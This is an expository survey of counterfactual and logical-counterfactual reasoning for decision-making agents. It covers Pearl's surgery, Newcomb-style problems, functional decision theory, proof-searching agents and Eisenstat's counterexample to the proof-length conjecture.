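The Possible World Box is incomplete as a design for an agent because it relies on the UpDater, and Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the UpDater works. Explaining it would mean solving the frame problem, the old problem in artificial intelligence of determining which beliefs a change affects. People do this quickly and fairly accurately, so it can be done, but a programmer would need to know how they do it or find another method.

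Another difficulty is that the UpDater treats a premise much as it would treat a newly learned fact. If the question is what would have happened if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, the box would therefore keep the belief that Kennedy was shot, and the answer would be that someone else would have done it. In Newcomb's problem, the UpDater would treat taking only the closed box as news that the million is inside, as EDT does. A different rule for removing beliefs would give CDT's answer. So keeping a supposition out of one's beliefs prevents contradictions but doesn't determine which action looks best.

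Nichols and Stich found that adults who pretended a banana was a telephone denied that they were pretending people can peel or eat telephones. The adults may have been thinking "this is a telephone", using "this" to refer to the banana without attributing any of the banana's properties to the telephone. An agent could similarly suppose "this output is 10" without describing the output as the result of particular code. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't tell the agent what else in the world depends on the output.

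### Models too simple to contain the contradiction

Another suggestion is to leave the facts that conflict with the action out of the agent's model from the start. All planners use simplified models, because nobody can track every atom. In a forum discussion, Charlie Steiner imagined an agent asking what would happen if it took an action that its source code provably doesn't take. A naive agent notices the contradiction and gives up, or decides the question must be about cosmic rays striking its transistors. A more sophisticated agent treats the question as being about a simplified model, in which a single node stands for everything that would otherwise conflict. In that model the agent takes the action, its code outputs the action, and perhaps the programmers don't immediately see a bug.

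TAG, the commenter who had corrected Demski about false suppositions, made a similar proposal. An agent with perfect knowledge could pretend to know less by building a simpler model, which would leave more of its actions possible. This resembles Leong's proposal to erase information, but the agent keeps its full knowledge outside the model. TAG also argued that prediction and counterfactual reasoning share a mechanism, because a model calculates an output from an input in the same way whether the input describes something that will happen or something that might have happened.

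For the two bills, the simplified model needs only a node for the action and a rule that taking a bill yields its face value. Problems arise when other things depend on the agent's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program, cooperating is best in a model with a single node for both programs' outputs, while defecting is best, as in CDT, in a model with a separate node for each. Neither model contains a contradiction, because the second omits the fact that the programs are identical.

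Steiner thought that a theorem about logical counterfactuals would turn out to be a theorem about how to build approximate models. That is reasonable, but accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the right model. Suppose the two programs have always defected. The one-node model predicts that both will defect again and get 1, and the two-node model predicts the same once it has learned that the other program almost never cooperates. The models differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent cooperated, and that prediction is never tested because the agent never cooperates.

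### Which facts may stay

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general question of which actual facts we may keep when we suppose that something had happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with a match that nobody struck. It seems true that if someone had struck it, it would have lit, because it was dry, there was oxygen in the room, and so on. One might try to list all such facts and say that the counterfactual is true because these facts, the striking and the laws of nature together entail that the match lit.

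Now suppose that someone is making sure no fire starts, and will strike the match only if it is wet. It no longer seems true that the match would have lit if struck. But the match is dry, so that fact is still on the list, and the list still entails that it would light if struck. To get the right answer, we have to take that fact off the list, because the match wouldn't have been dry if this person had struck it. But this reason is itself a counterfactual, and the list was supposed to explain counterfactuals without using any.

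The example changes when the person holding the dry match is the one wondering whether striking it would be safe. If she reasons that she strikes only wet matches, so this one would be wet if she struck it, she will conclude that striking it is harmless and may start a fire. An onlooker can reasonably assume that she would keep to her habit and that the match would therefore be wet. But when she is deciding what to do, she has to assume that the match would still be dry and that she would be breaking her habit, even though the habit is as real as the dryness.

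Some philosophers have doubted that every counterfactual question has an answer. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Willard Quine thought that no fact about the world could settle the question. David Lewis concluded that the context and the speaker's purposes help determine which possibilities count. That is acceptable in conversation, but an agent that evaluates its actions this way needs a rule for choosing the context, because different contexts can favour different actions.

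### Cutting the arrows into the action

Judea Pearl's surgery gives a definite answer to Goodman's question: keep everything that the action doesn't influence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, sets out the method with structural equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its causes. His running example is the smoking lesion, the case to which Demski compared Troll Bridge. He allows smoking to cause cancer too, but in the simpler version here it is harmless:

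```
lesion -----> smoking -----> utility
   |                            ^
   +--------> cancer -----------+
```

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke, and of those who don't, 20% smoke. For simplicity, assume that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking adds 10 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 100.

We suppose that a person smokes by deleting the equation that determines smoking, writing "smokes" wherever smoking appears in the other equations, and recalculating. The lesion is a cause of smoking and not an effect, so its probability stays at 50%. Conditioning instead raises that probability to 80% for a smoker and lowers it to 20% for a non-smoker.

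| | Value by conditioning | Value by surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 10 − 80 = −70 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Doesn't smoke | −20 | −50 |

Giving up smoking has the higher value under conditioning, but under surgery smoking comes out ahead by 10, which is what smoking is worth to the agent. Surgery defines both values even for an agent who is certain not to smoke. It is a sandboxed supposition with an exact rule for step 2. The agent keeps the original model, including its equation for smoking, as its real picture of the world.

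Sjölander's definition of an agent shows how much an agent can know about itself and still use this method. He defines an agent as one particular setting of all the background factors in the model. These factors determine every variable, including the action, so an agent that knew its own setting could deduce what it will do. In the "personal decision theory" he proposes, each such agent chooses the action with the best result for itself, whereas CDT, as he defines it, chooses the action with the best average result in the population. If smoking suited 60% of people and harmed the other 40%, this version of CDT would have everyone smoke, while personal decision theory would have only the 60% smoke.

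Sjölander adds that distinguishing causal from evidential utility makes little sense for a single agent, because an action has the same result whether the agent chooses it or an outside intervention forces it. This is right for the action the agent actually takes, but not for the other actions, which are the ones that matter here. The agent's background factors give those actions a probability of 0, so their evidential utility is 0/0, while surgery still yields a number for their causal utility.

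Surgery does not fully escape Goodman's circle, because someone has to supply the arrows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Woodward, philosophers who analyse causation with these models, understand the basic equations as counterfactual claims. On that reading, an equation that makes C depend on A and B means that C would have been true if A and B had been. Surgery therefore derives new counterfactuals from old ones. For smoking, experimenters can check the old ones by letting a coin toss decide who smokes, which actually cuts the arrow from the lesion. But no experiment can change what a program returns while leaving its code and input as they are.

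### A sender that must consider what it will never do

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, came across the problem in the design of communication protocols. A sender wants to pass one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver. The line delivers every message, but takes five rounds to do so. If the sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, it sends the bit ten times. If it stops as soon as it knows that the receiver has the bit, it sends it five times. Once would be enough, so one might write:

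```
if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing
otherwise, send the bit
```

No sender can follow this instruction. In this framework, a run is a complete history of the system, and a sender knows whatever is true in every run that its program could produce and that fits what it has seen. It therefore knows how its program behaves. If it is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should do nothing. If it is never going to send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so it should send it. Halpern and Moses mention that this instruction appeared in a textbook draft, and that it took them several months to realise what was wrong with it.

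The sender should ask whether the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing now, which a material conditional doesn't express. Suppose the test is whether the sender knows "if I do nothing now, the receiver will eventually get the bit". A sender that is about to send knows the "if" part is false, so it knows the whole conditional is true and, following the instruction, does nothing. A sender that will never send finds the conditional false and has to send. As with the two bills, a true conditional about an untaken action leads to the wrong choice.

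Halpern and Moses replace it with a counterfactual, which they evaluate over all the runs that any program could produce on this line. With this larger set of runs, the sender no longer knows which program it is running. They solve this problem by ranking the runs. Runs of the sender's actual program have rank 0, and all others have a higher rank, such as the number of times someone departs from the program. The sender believes whatever holds in the lowest-ranked runs that fit what it has seen. It therefore believes it is following its program, and as long as it does, its beliefs are true.

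To find out what would happen if it did nothing now, the sender looks at runs with the same history up to this moment. In these runs it does nothing in the next round, and afterwards everyone follows their programs again. The revised instruction is then:

```
if you believe that the receiver would eventually get the bit
    even if you did nothing now, do nothing
otherwise, send the bit
```

A program that sends the bit only in round 1 obeys this instruction. If it did nothing in round 1, it would never send, so it has to send then. From round 2 onwards the message is on its way, so it may do nothing. A program that sends whenever it has not yet sent behaves identically in practice, but it breaks the instruction. If it did nothing in round 1, it would send in round 2 and the bit would still arrive, so it should have done nothing in round 1. What the sender should do now therefore depends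 on what it would do later in a run that never happens. For the same reason, a program that waits until round 100 and then sends once also obeys the instruction.

Halpern and Moses also mention weakening the definition of knowledge so that the sender no longer knows its own program. That would be a form of limited self-knowledge, and they found it unclear how to do it without losing what makes such programs attractive. Their own solution separates belief from supposition by making the sender's beliefs depend only on the lowest-ranked runs, while its suppositions can involve any run. They say that the designer must still specify which runs count as closest, and that the philosophical literature offers no guidance on this.

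### When the action changes and the intention does not

In the run where the sender does nothing, its memory up to that point is the same as in reality, and only its next action differs. This causes no problem in the example, because the receiver sees the sender's messages but not its memory. It can cause a problem if something in the world reads the memory.

One participant in the forum exchange about free will, who thought there was no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, objected that surgery changes an agent's action but not the earlier state that produced it, so the two don't match. Anything in the model that inspects the earlier state can detect the edit and behave in ways it never would in reality.

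For example, suppose a machine has one button that pays 10 dollars and another that pays 5. The agent's memory records its decision just before its hand moves, and the machine can read the memory. The machine's owner promises 1,000 dollars to anyone who presses the 5 button while their memory contains "10". Suppose the agent expects to press the 10 button. To evaluate the 5 button, it changes the action in its model but leaves the memory as "10", so in the model the 5 button pays 1,000 dollars. The agent therefore decides to press the 5 button, its memory records "5", and it gets 5 dollars. The owner never has to pay the 1,000 dollars, because in reality the recorded decision always matches the button pressed.

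A Newcomb predictor can exploit the same gap. Suppose that it scans the player's brain the day before, that the state it scans fixes what the player will do, and that it reads this state correctly 99 times in 100. The expected payoffs depend on what the player edits:

| What the player edits | Takes only the closed box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The action, while the brain state is "take both" | $10,000 | $11,000 |
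| The action, while the brain state is "take one" | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The brain state, and the action follows | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Editing the action makes taking both boxes look better by $1,000, whichever brain state the player has. But when a player whose state is "take both" supposes taking one, the predictor in the edited model is wrong 99 times in 100, although the player believes it is right 99 times in 100. No group of real players averages $10,000 or $991,000, because a real player's action always matches their brain state. Editing the brain state instead removes the mismatch and makes taking one box look better by $979,000.

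A causal decision theorist would reply that the mismatch is intended, because a model of the action's effects should leave yesterday's scan unchanged. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is more or less about whether this reply is good. The machine with two buttons is harder to explain away, because it reads the memory today and everyone who acts on the forecast of 1,000 dollars gets only 5 dollars.

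Another participant in the forum exchange defended surgery as an operation on one's model that works well enough in experiments. That seems true because experiments randomise treatment. When a coin flip determines who gets a drug, the patients' inclinations don't cause the treatment, so mismatches between the two really occur and the model should include them. But an agent's ordinary actions come about through its intentions, so a model in which they don't describes a different process.

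### Editing further upstream

The natural repair is to edit a cause of the action instead of the action. Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem includes a variable for the player's decision theory. The prediction depends on this theory and on other facts about the player, such as age, sex and education. The model has no arrow from the action to the prediction, so editing the action leaves the prediction fixed. Editing the decision theory can change the prediction, for instance if the theory affects the player's eye movements or brain activity and the predictor measures these.

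Sjölander uses this to compare theories. He imagines a policy-maker who could teach everyone the same decision theory and wants people to end up with as much as possible. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of the prediction "both boxes" is higher if everyone learns CDT than if everyone learns EDT. CDT's followers gain $1,000 by taking both boxes and lose 1,000,000Δ dollars on average through the prediction. CDT therefore does better only if

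Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

The calculation assumes that players have accurate models of the world and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Two predictors with similar records can then give opposite results:

| What the predictor uses | Chance it predicts "both" if all learn CDT | Chance it predicts "both" if all learn EDT | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
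|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 99% | 1% | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Age and education only | 50% | 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The second predictor may have been very accurate in the past, if age and education were good guides to how people chose. But its predictions don't change when the policy-maker changes the theory people follow. A theory that randomises could do better than one that always takes one box or one that always takes both. If a predictor expects players to take both boxes only when they are more likely than not to do so, then taking both exactly half the time earns $1,000,500 on average.

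A defender of CDT can accept these results. The measure rates the effects of teaching a theory, including its effects on the prediction, and CDT recommends becoming a person who takes one box if one can still influence the predictor. The defender denies that taking one box is better once the money is in place. Sjölander distinguishes between comparing acts and comparing the theories that produce them, and his threshold applies to theories. He also proves that personal decision theory does best by this measure when players' models are accurate and the theory affects their payoffs only through their actions. Newcomb's predictor can violate the second condition.

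Editing an earlier cause of the action moves the mismatch earlier too. If we edit the player's decision theory but not their education, the model contains people whose education would lead them to one theory but who follow another. This is fine for a policy-maker, because teaching can produce such people. For a player who is trying to decide, it is as artificial as a hand that disobeys the brain. We could go on to edit the education, the teachers and whatever influenced them. If we never stopped, we would be supposing a different past all the way back, as Dorr does, and would have to say which of the many possible pasts we meant.

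One might stop at the earliest event that the present deliberation affects. With the two-button machine, that event is the agent's memory of its decision, and the agent correctly takes the 10. But in Newcomb's problem, the brain scan took place yesterday, before the deliberation, so this rule leaves the prediction unchanged and recommends taking both boxes. People who favour one box will want to edit an earlier event. The choice of where to stop is therefore another form of the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem, which the diagram doesn't resolve.

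With some predictors, the agent has nothing suitable to edit. Suppose the predictor never looks at the agent but ran a copy of the agent's code on another computer last week. Editing the agent's memory or intention doesn't affect last week's run, so the mismatch remains. Editing the code that both computers received would change both runs, but the agent would then be supposing that it is a different program. To change both runs while keeping the code, it has to suppose that the same code returns something else, and what the code returns is a mathematical fact.

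## Supposing that a mathematical fact is otherwise

A separate model keeps a supposition out of the agent's beliefs, but the model can contain a contradiction. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same program, f, which in fact returns "defect". To evaluate cooperating, one player builds a temporary model and adds f() = cooperate. The model also contains the code of f and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and logic, which together imply f() = defect.

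Tracing the code shows that f() = defect. This contradicts the supposition that f() = cooperate, so the model entails every possible payoff. The player's own beliefs stay consistent, but it has learned nothing about what payoff it would get by cooperating.

The player could leave the code of f out of its model and keep only the fact that both players run f. If it then supposes that f returns "cooperate", both players cooperate in the model and each gets 2. This works when the other player is an exact copy, but not when the other player runs g, a differently written program that always returns what f returns. The proof that f and g agree depends on the code of both, so without the code of f nothing in the model connects them. In the model, g still defects if its code is kept, and might do anything if its code is removed too. The player therefore has to decide which parts of mathematics to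 give up when it supposes that f returns something else.

### Whether a statement about the impossible can be false

Philosophers ask a similar question about counterpossibles. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) compare "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" with "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised." The first sounds false and the second true.

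Both are true on the orthodox view, called vacuism. David Lewis's theory considers only the closest possible worlds where the "if" part holds, and no possible world contains a squared circle, so neither sentence has an exception. Lewis imagined someone responding to an impossible supposition with a shrug, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Timothy Williamson also defends vacuism, because it keeps a stronger logic. Mathematical practice gives the view some support. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians who suppose there is a largest prime accept whatever follows, including a contradiction.

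Vacuism gives the player no way to rank its two actions. Since f returns "defect", it is true on this view that the player would get 2 if f returned "cooperate", and also true that it would get 0. The player gets 1 by defecting, but has no single payoff for cooperating to compare with that.

Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. Many of them add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory. An impossible world is a set of sentences that can't all be true together, and it can count as one of the closest worlds. In the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, medicine is much as it is here, so the first sentence is false.

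This allows a single payoff but doesn't determine which one. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* proves that in the basic version of the theory, counterfactuals behave like unrelated atomic sentences, so any pattern of truth and falsehood among them is allowed as long as it respects ordinary logic. The player would get 2 by cooperating in one model and 0 in another. Philosophers often add two constraints: a possible supposition should lead only to possible worlds, and if a supposition is true, the actual world should be among the closest. Neither applies to f() = cooperate, which is impossible and false. A third constraint implies only that if f returned "cooperate", it would return "cooperate".

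Kocurek and Jerzak take a middle position, at least for suppositions that break the laws of logic. They start from an ordinary dispute about words. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, and a defender of the decision might say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too. If we hold the new definition fixed, the sentence is about a Pluto with a different orbit, and it is false because changing Pluto's orbit wouldn't change the orbits of Ceres and Eris. But the speaker means that a looser definition would include all three, which is true.

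In their theory, a sentence is true or false relative to a world and a convention, which assigns meanings to words, including "not" and "and". A counterfactual can change the world or the convention. Their example is the claim that if the Liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") were both true and untrue, the moon would be made of green cheese. This claim is trivially true under the classical meanings of the logical words, and it can be false only if at least one of those meanings changes.

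Kocurek and Jerzak are less sure that mathematical suppositions work this way. If they do, the player can reinterpret f() = cooperate in several ways, which lead to different payoffs. It could let "cooperate" mean what we call defecting, in which case the supposition is true and the player still gets 1. It could let "f" name another program, but then it is supposing that it is a different kind of agent, which is close to Schwarz's own alternative. Kocurek and Jerzak say that the context determines what shifts. They also prove that their theory and the basic impossible-worlds theory make exactly the same inferences valid, so the player can derive the same conclusions from either. Both theories explain how sentences about impossible things could be false, but neither was meant to give advice, and an agent needs to know which of these sentences are false.

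### Editing the output of a shared program

Programmers can try to do without a general theory of logical counterfactuals, because an agent only needs to suppose things about its own output. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein build on an idea that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky reached independently. The idea is that an agent should evaluate an action by supposing a change in the logical output of its algorithm rather than in the physical output of its hardware.

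Their first attempt adapts Pearl's surgery to a graph that contains algorithms as well as physical events:

```
              f()
             /   \
     my action   twin's action
             \   /
           my payoff
```

CDT edits "my action", and the change never reaches the twin. The new method edits f(), and the change travels down both branches. With the usual payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), the values are:

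| What the agent edits | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Its action, if the twin cooperates with probability p | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| The output of f, which both players run | 2 | 1 |
| The output of f, against an opponent that copies it 80% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the opponent does the opposite of f in the remaining 20% of cases. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3. The agent should cooperate as long as the opponent copies it more than 75% of the time.

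The arithmetic is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no procedure for drawing it. CDT's graph needs a node for the agent's action, and drawing this one also requires a way to recognise an algorithm in whatever machine or programming language it appears. A search for perfect copies of f would miss the opponent that copies f 80% of the time, because that opponent isn't running f. The graph has to show its action as depending on both f() and a source of randomness.

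The second obstacle is deciding how a change should spread. If f() becomes "cooperate", a program that calls f clearly changes with it. It is much less clear what happens to a program that never mentions f but tends to give the same output, such as one that bases its choice on a rough model of how the agent thinks.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn this kind of surgery into a complete decision theory by taking the graph as given. The agent has probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observations x. It chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

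E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

where V is the agent's utility and "do" stands for Pearl's surgery. CDT's formula looks almost the same, except that it sets the node for the physical action. Here the node stands for the output of the very calculation that the agent is performing. The agent can refer to that output by quining, without knowing what it is.

The arrows represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the same sum. The calculators might also both happen to be pink, but their colours don't depend on anything in common. If one had been green, the other would still be pink.

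A good predictor resembles the second calculator. In Newcomb's problem, it has a model of the agent's decision function, so an edit to the function's output also changes the model's result and the contents of the box. FDT therefore gives the two options the same values as EDT and recommends taking one box. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't calculate anything about the agent, so the edit doesn't change it and a follower of FDT smokes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. On this analysis, FDT should recommend smoking there too, because the edit may change what other people who share the rule choose, but not anything that matters to the agent.

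The edit can also reach a prediction that the agent already knows to be favourable. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 there. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, followers of CDT and EDT see no reason to pay, so they can't promise honestly and the driver usually leaves them behind. A follower of FDT edits what her function returns on the input "I am in the city", and the driver's judgement changes with it. If being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the two outputs are worth:

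- Pay: −0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −$10,990
- Refuse: −0.99 × 1,000,000 = −$990,000

She pays, and so the driver nearly always rescues people like her.

Schwarz thinks this reasoning gives terrible advice in similar cases. Suppose someone who has been blackmailed can avoid ruin by paying $1. FDT tells her to refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding the blackmail isn't one of her options. Whether FDT's followers do better depends on whether one counts only the outcome of the choice they face or also how often they face such choices.

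His next case concerns how much else changes when we suppose that FDT's output is different. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. But he exists whatever he chooses, so this looks like a clear loss. A defender of FDT could deny that the father's decision depends on exactly the same function with the same inputs, but would then need a way to tell when two decisions share a function.

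### Which other facts change too

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes a mathematical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario where that sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as an input. They say working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

A small example shows what is missing. An agent's program returns 0 or 1, and in fact returns 0. Let d be 0 if some distant digit of π is even and 1 if it is odd, and suppose it is even. Let s be 0 if the program's output equals d, and 1 if it doesn't. The actual values are then output 0, d = 0 and s = 0. If the output were 1, at least one other value would have to change:

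| What stays fixed | Output | d | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the output matches the digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent wins a prize when the digit is even, returning 1 appears to lose the prize in the second row. Nobody would accept that, but each row changes exactly one other fact, so a rule of changing as little as possible gives no reason to prefer either one. A table of probabilities for the three values doesn't help either, because it shows how the values are correlated but not which depends on which.

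Experiments don't help either, because we can't randomize the value of 6288 + 1048 the way we can randomize who smokes. Running the program again gives the same output, and running a different program tests a different mathematical fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. This is a reasonable defence of research on FDT, but the comparison with conjectures is weak because a mathematician who supposes that an open conjecture is false doesn't know of a contradiction, while the agent may know its actual output.

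They also ask whether the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that it used a different function, and they answer that this doesn't help. The predictor studied the agent's actual function, so for the prediction to match, the agent must suppose that the predictor treats the actual function as if it behaved like the imagined one.

Schwarz has two technical worries about the supposition. An agent that supposes f() = cooperate presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, but elementary arithmetic and the code of f entail that f() = defect. The agent would then be certain of some premises but not of what follows from them, so its beliefs would violate the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by Jim Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler principles, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires beliefs that obey the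 laws of probability.

The other worry is that supposing a different output for f on one input doesn't settle its outputs on other inputs. Suppose the twins play in rooms of different colours, and f receives the colour as input but does not use it. The agent is in the red room and its twin is in the blue one. To evaluate cooperating, the agent supposes that f(red) = cooperate. If f(blue) changes as well, the agent gets 2 by cooperating. If f(blue) keeps its actual value, "defect", the agent gets 0 by cooperating and does better by defecting. The first result seems right, since f does not use the colour. But that is a fact about f's code, and the supposition contradicts the code.

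In Meulemans and colleagues' more recent theory of agents that predict themselves, the modeller also supplies the missing information. To ask what would happen if an agent changed its behaviour, they first specify a set of allowed universes. The relations among agents in that set can come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer who makes a program play against itself. Specifying these relations is harmless when the designer knows that both players run the same program, but it doesn't help an agent that meets a stranger.

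### Letting proofs find the connections

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. Given the agent's program A and the world program U, it runs as follows:

```
for each payoff, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "if A() = a then U() = this payoff", return a
return the first action on the list
```

As with the earlier proof-searching agents, nobody has to mark where the agent appears in the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, the agent finds no proof that either action yields a payoff of 3. It then looks for a payoff of 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and cooperates.

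The procedure needs a halting oracle to determine when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because the procedure is meant to define good choice, and nobody intends to run it. It also needs the relevant facts about the world to be provable. If payoffs depend on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about this one, PA may prove nothing useful.

They consider another failure more serious. Suppose we use the procedure to find the best action for a different program, one that always chooses Low. High gives a utility of 3, Medium gives 2 and Low gives 1. PA proves that this program doesn't choose Medium, so it also proves "if A() = Medium then U() = 3". If the search tries Medium before High, it names Medium as the best action. The procedure avoids this mistake about its own choice because it works as an implicit chicken rule. Its success therefore comes from how it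 acts on proofs, and it is plainly wrong as an account of what would happen if a program did something else.

One can also test provable conditionals against the rules that causal counterfactuals obey. Pearl and David Galles gave three axioms for the latter, and *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) reads "if x were so, y would be" as "PA proves that x implies y". The axioms then become:

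- Effectiveness: if x were so, x would be so.
- Composition: if w would be so given x, then adding w to the supposition x doesn't change what follows.
- Reversibility: if y would be so given x and w, and w would be so given x and y, then y would be so given x alone.

The first two always hold. Reversibility holds if PA proves that x implies y or that x implies w, but can fail otherwise. For example, let x be "0 = 0", and let y and w both be "PA is consistent". Each of y and w follows from the other, but PA can't prove either from x.

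Satisfying all three axioms would not be enough for an agent. If PA proves that x is false, it also proves that x implies everything, so all three axioms hold. In Pearl's setting, every variable has exactly one value after surgery, so this doesn't need to be an axiom. Provable conditionals lack this property, and an agent can't compare actions without it.

### The conjecture that real consequences have short proofs

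If PA proves both "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", perhaps the lengths of the proofs can distinguish the real consequence from the spurious one. The first follows from two lines of the world program, while the second may require a long calculation of what the agent does.

At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof that P implies Q is much shorter than the shortest proof that P implies not-Q, then Q is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of P. He deliberately left "much shorter" and "legitimate" undefined, because a convincing counterexample would not depend on the exact definitions. Most people at the workshop expected to find a counterexample quickly, and when they failed, they named the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

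Sam Eisenstat then found one, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

PA proves that if A() = 1 then U() = 0, although one would expect action 1 to yield 10 because PA is consistent. To see why PA proves this, let T be PA with the added assumptions that A() = 1 and that U() is not 0.

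1. According to T, PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. A returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
4. PA thus proves both of T's extra assumptions. Adding them to PA can't create a contradiction if PA has none, so by step 1, T is consistent.
5. All of this reasoning takes place inside T, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that. T is therefore inconsistent.
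6. PA therefore refutes the two extra assumptions together, which means that it proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

PA can't prove the opposite conditional, that U() is not 0 if A() = 1, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA does prove that U() = 0 if A() = 1, so under the conjecture, a payoff of 0 is the real consequence of action 1. By the same reasoning, the conjecture implies that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

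The example also works when both proofs exist. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, PA can prove that the agent takes action 2 by checking the whole search, and therefore that action 1 implies anything, including a payoff of 10. The proof of a payoff of 10 must be longer than n, while the length of the proof of a payoff of 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so the difference in length can be arbitrarily large.

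Step 2 gives a reason to trust our intuitions here, even though few people have firm views about the consistency of arithmetic in imaginary situations. It infers from the agent's action that the proof search must have succeeded, although the search causes the action. The inference is valid, but Pearl's surgery blocks inferences from an action back to its causes. In Troll Bridge, the agent acts on a proof with the same flaw.

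*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by changing the premises. One reasons from the action together with the facts one cares about, even if they contradict the action, rather than from the action alone. One then gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1 that is high if the sentence has a short proof from these premises and its negation has only a long one. One such value is n / (p + n), where p is the length of the sentence's proof and n is the length of its negation's proof. If p is 20 and n is 180, the sentence gets 0.9 and its negation gets 0.1.

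In the counterexample, the premises would be that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. They contradict each other, but a payoff of 10 follows from them in a few lines, while a payoff of 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. So a payoff of 10 gets a value near 1. The proposal also explains why one can reason sensibly about mathematics while supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false: the theorem's proof is very long, so a contradiction takes a long time to appear. The proposal fits the history of set theory less well, because early set theorists reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few steps.

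Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. Even in the case it gets right, someone had to choose to include the consistency of PA among the premises and leave out the agent's actual output. This is Goodman's problem of which facts to keep, applied to facts of arithmetic instead of facts such as whether a match is dry.

### Later attempts

*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into a variant of logical induction. Its prices are "valuations", a generalisation of probabilities, so that it gives definite answers about impossible worlds. That removes the 0/0, but a definite answer can still be a poor guide to action. The failures of the two conjectures are also a reason to doubt answers that rest on proof length.

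*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* (Bunthut, 2020) again uses surgery, this time on a graph of sentences. Each line joins two sentences that a single rule of inference turns into each other, and a proof is a path from the axioms. Changing only one sentence has no effect, because the same proofs can go around it through its double negation. Bunthut therefore picks a set of sentences that every path to a given sentence must cross, negates some of them, blocks the old inferences through them, and checks which conclusions can still be reached. An agent that supposed f() = cooperate would then also lose the steps from which it could derive f() = defect again. The method still lacks a rule for choosing the set. Many sets block every path, and Bunthut suggests that the sentence an agent wants to suppose may not determine which one to use.

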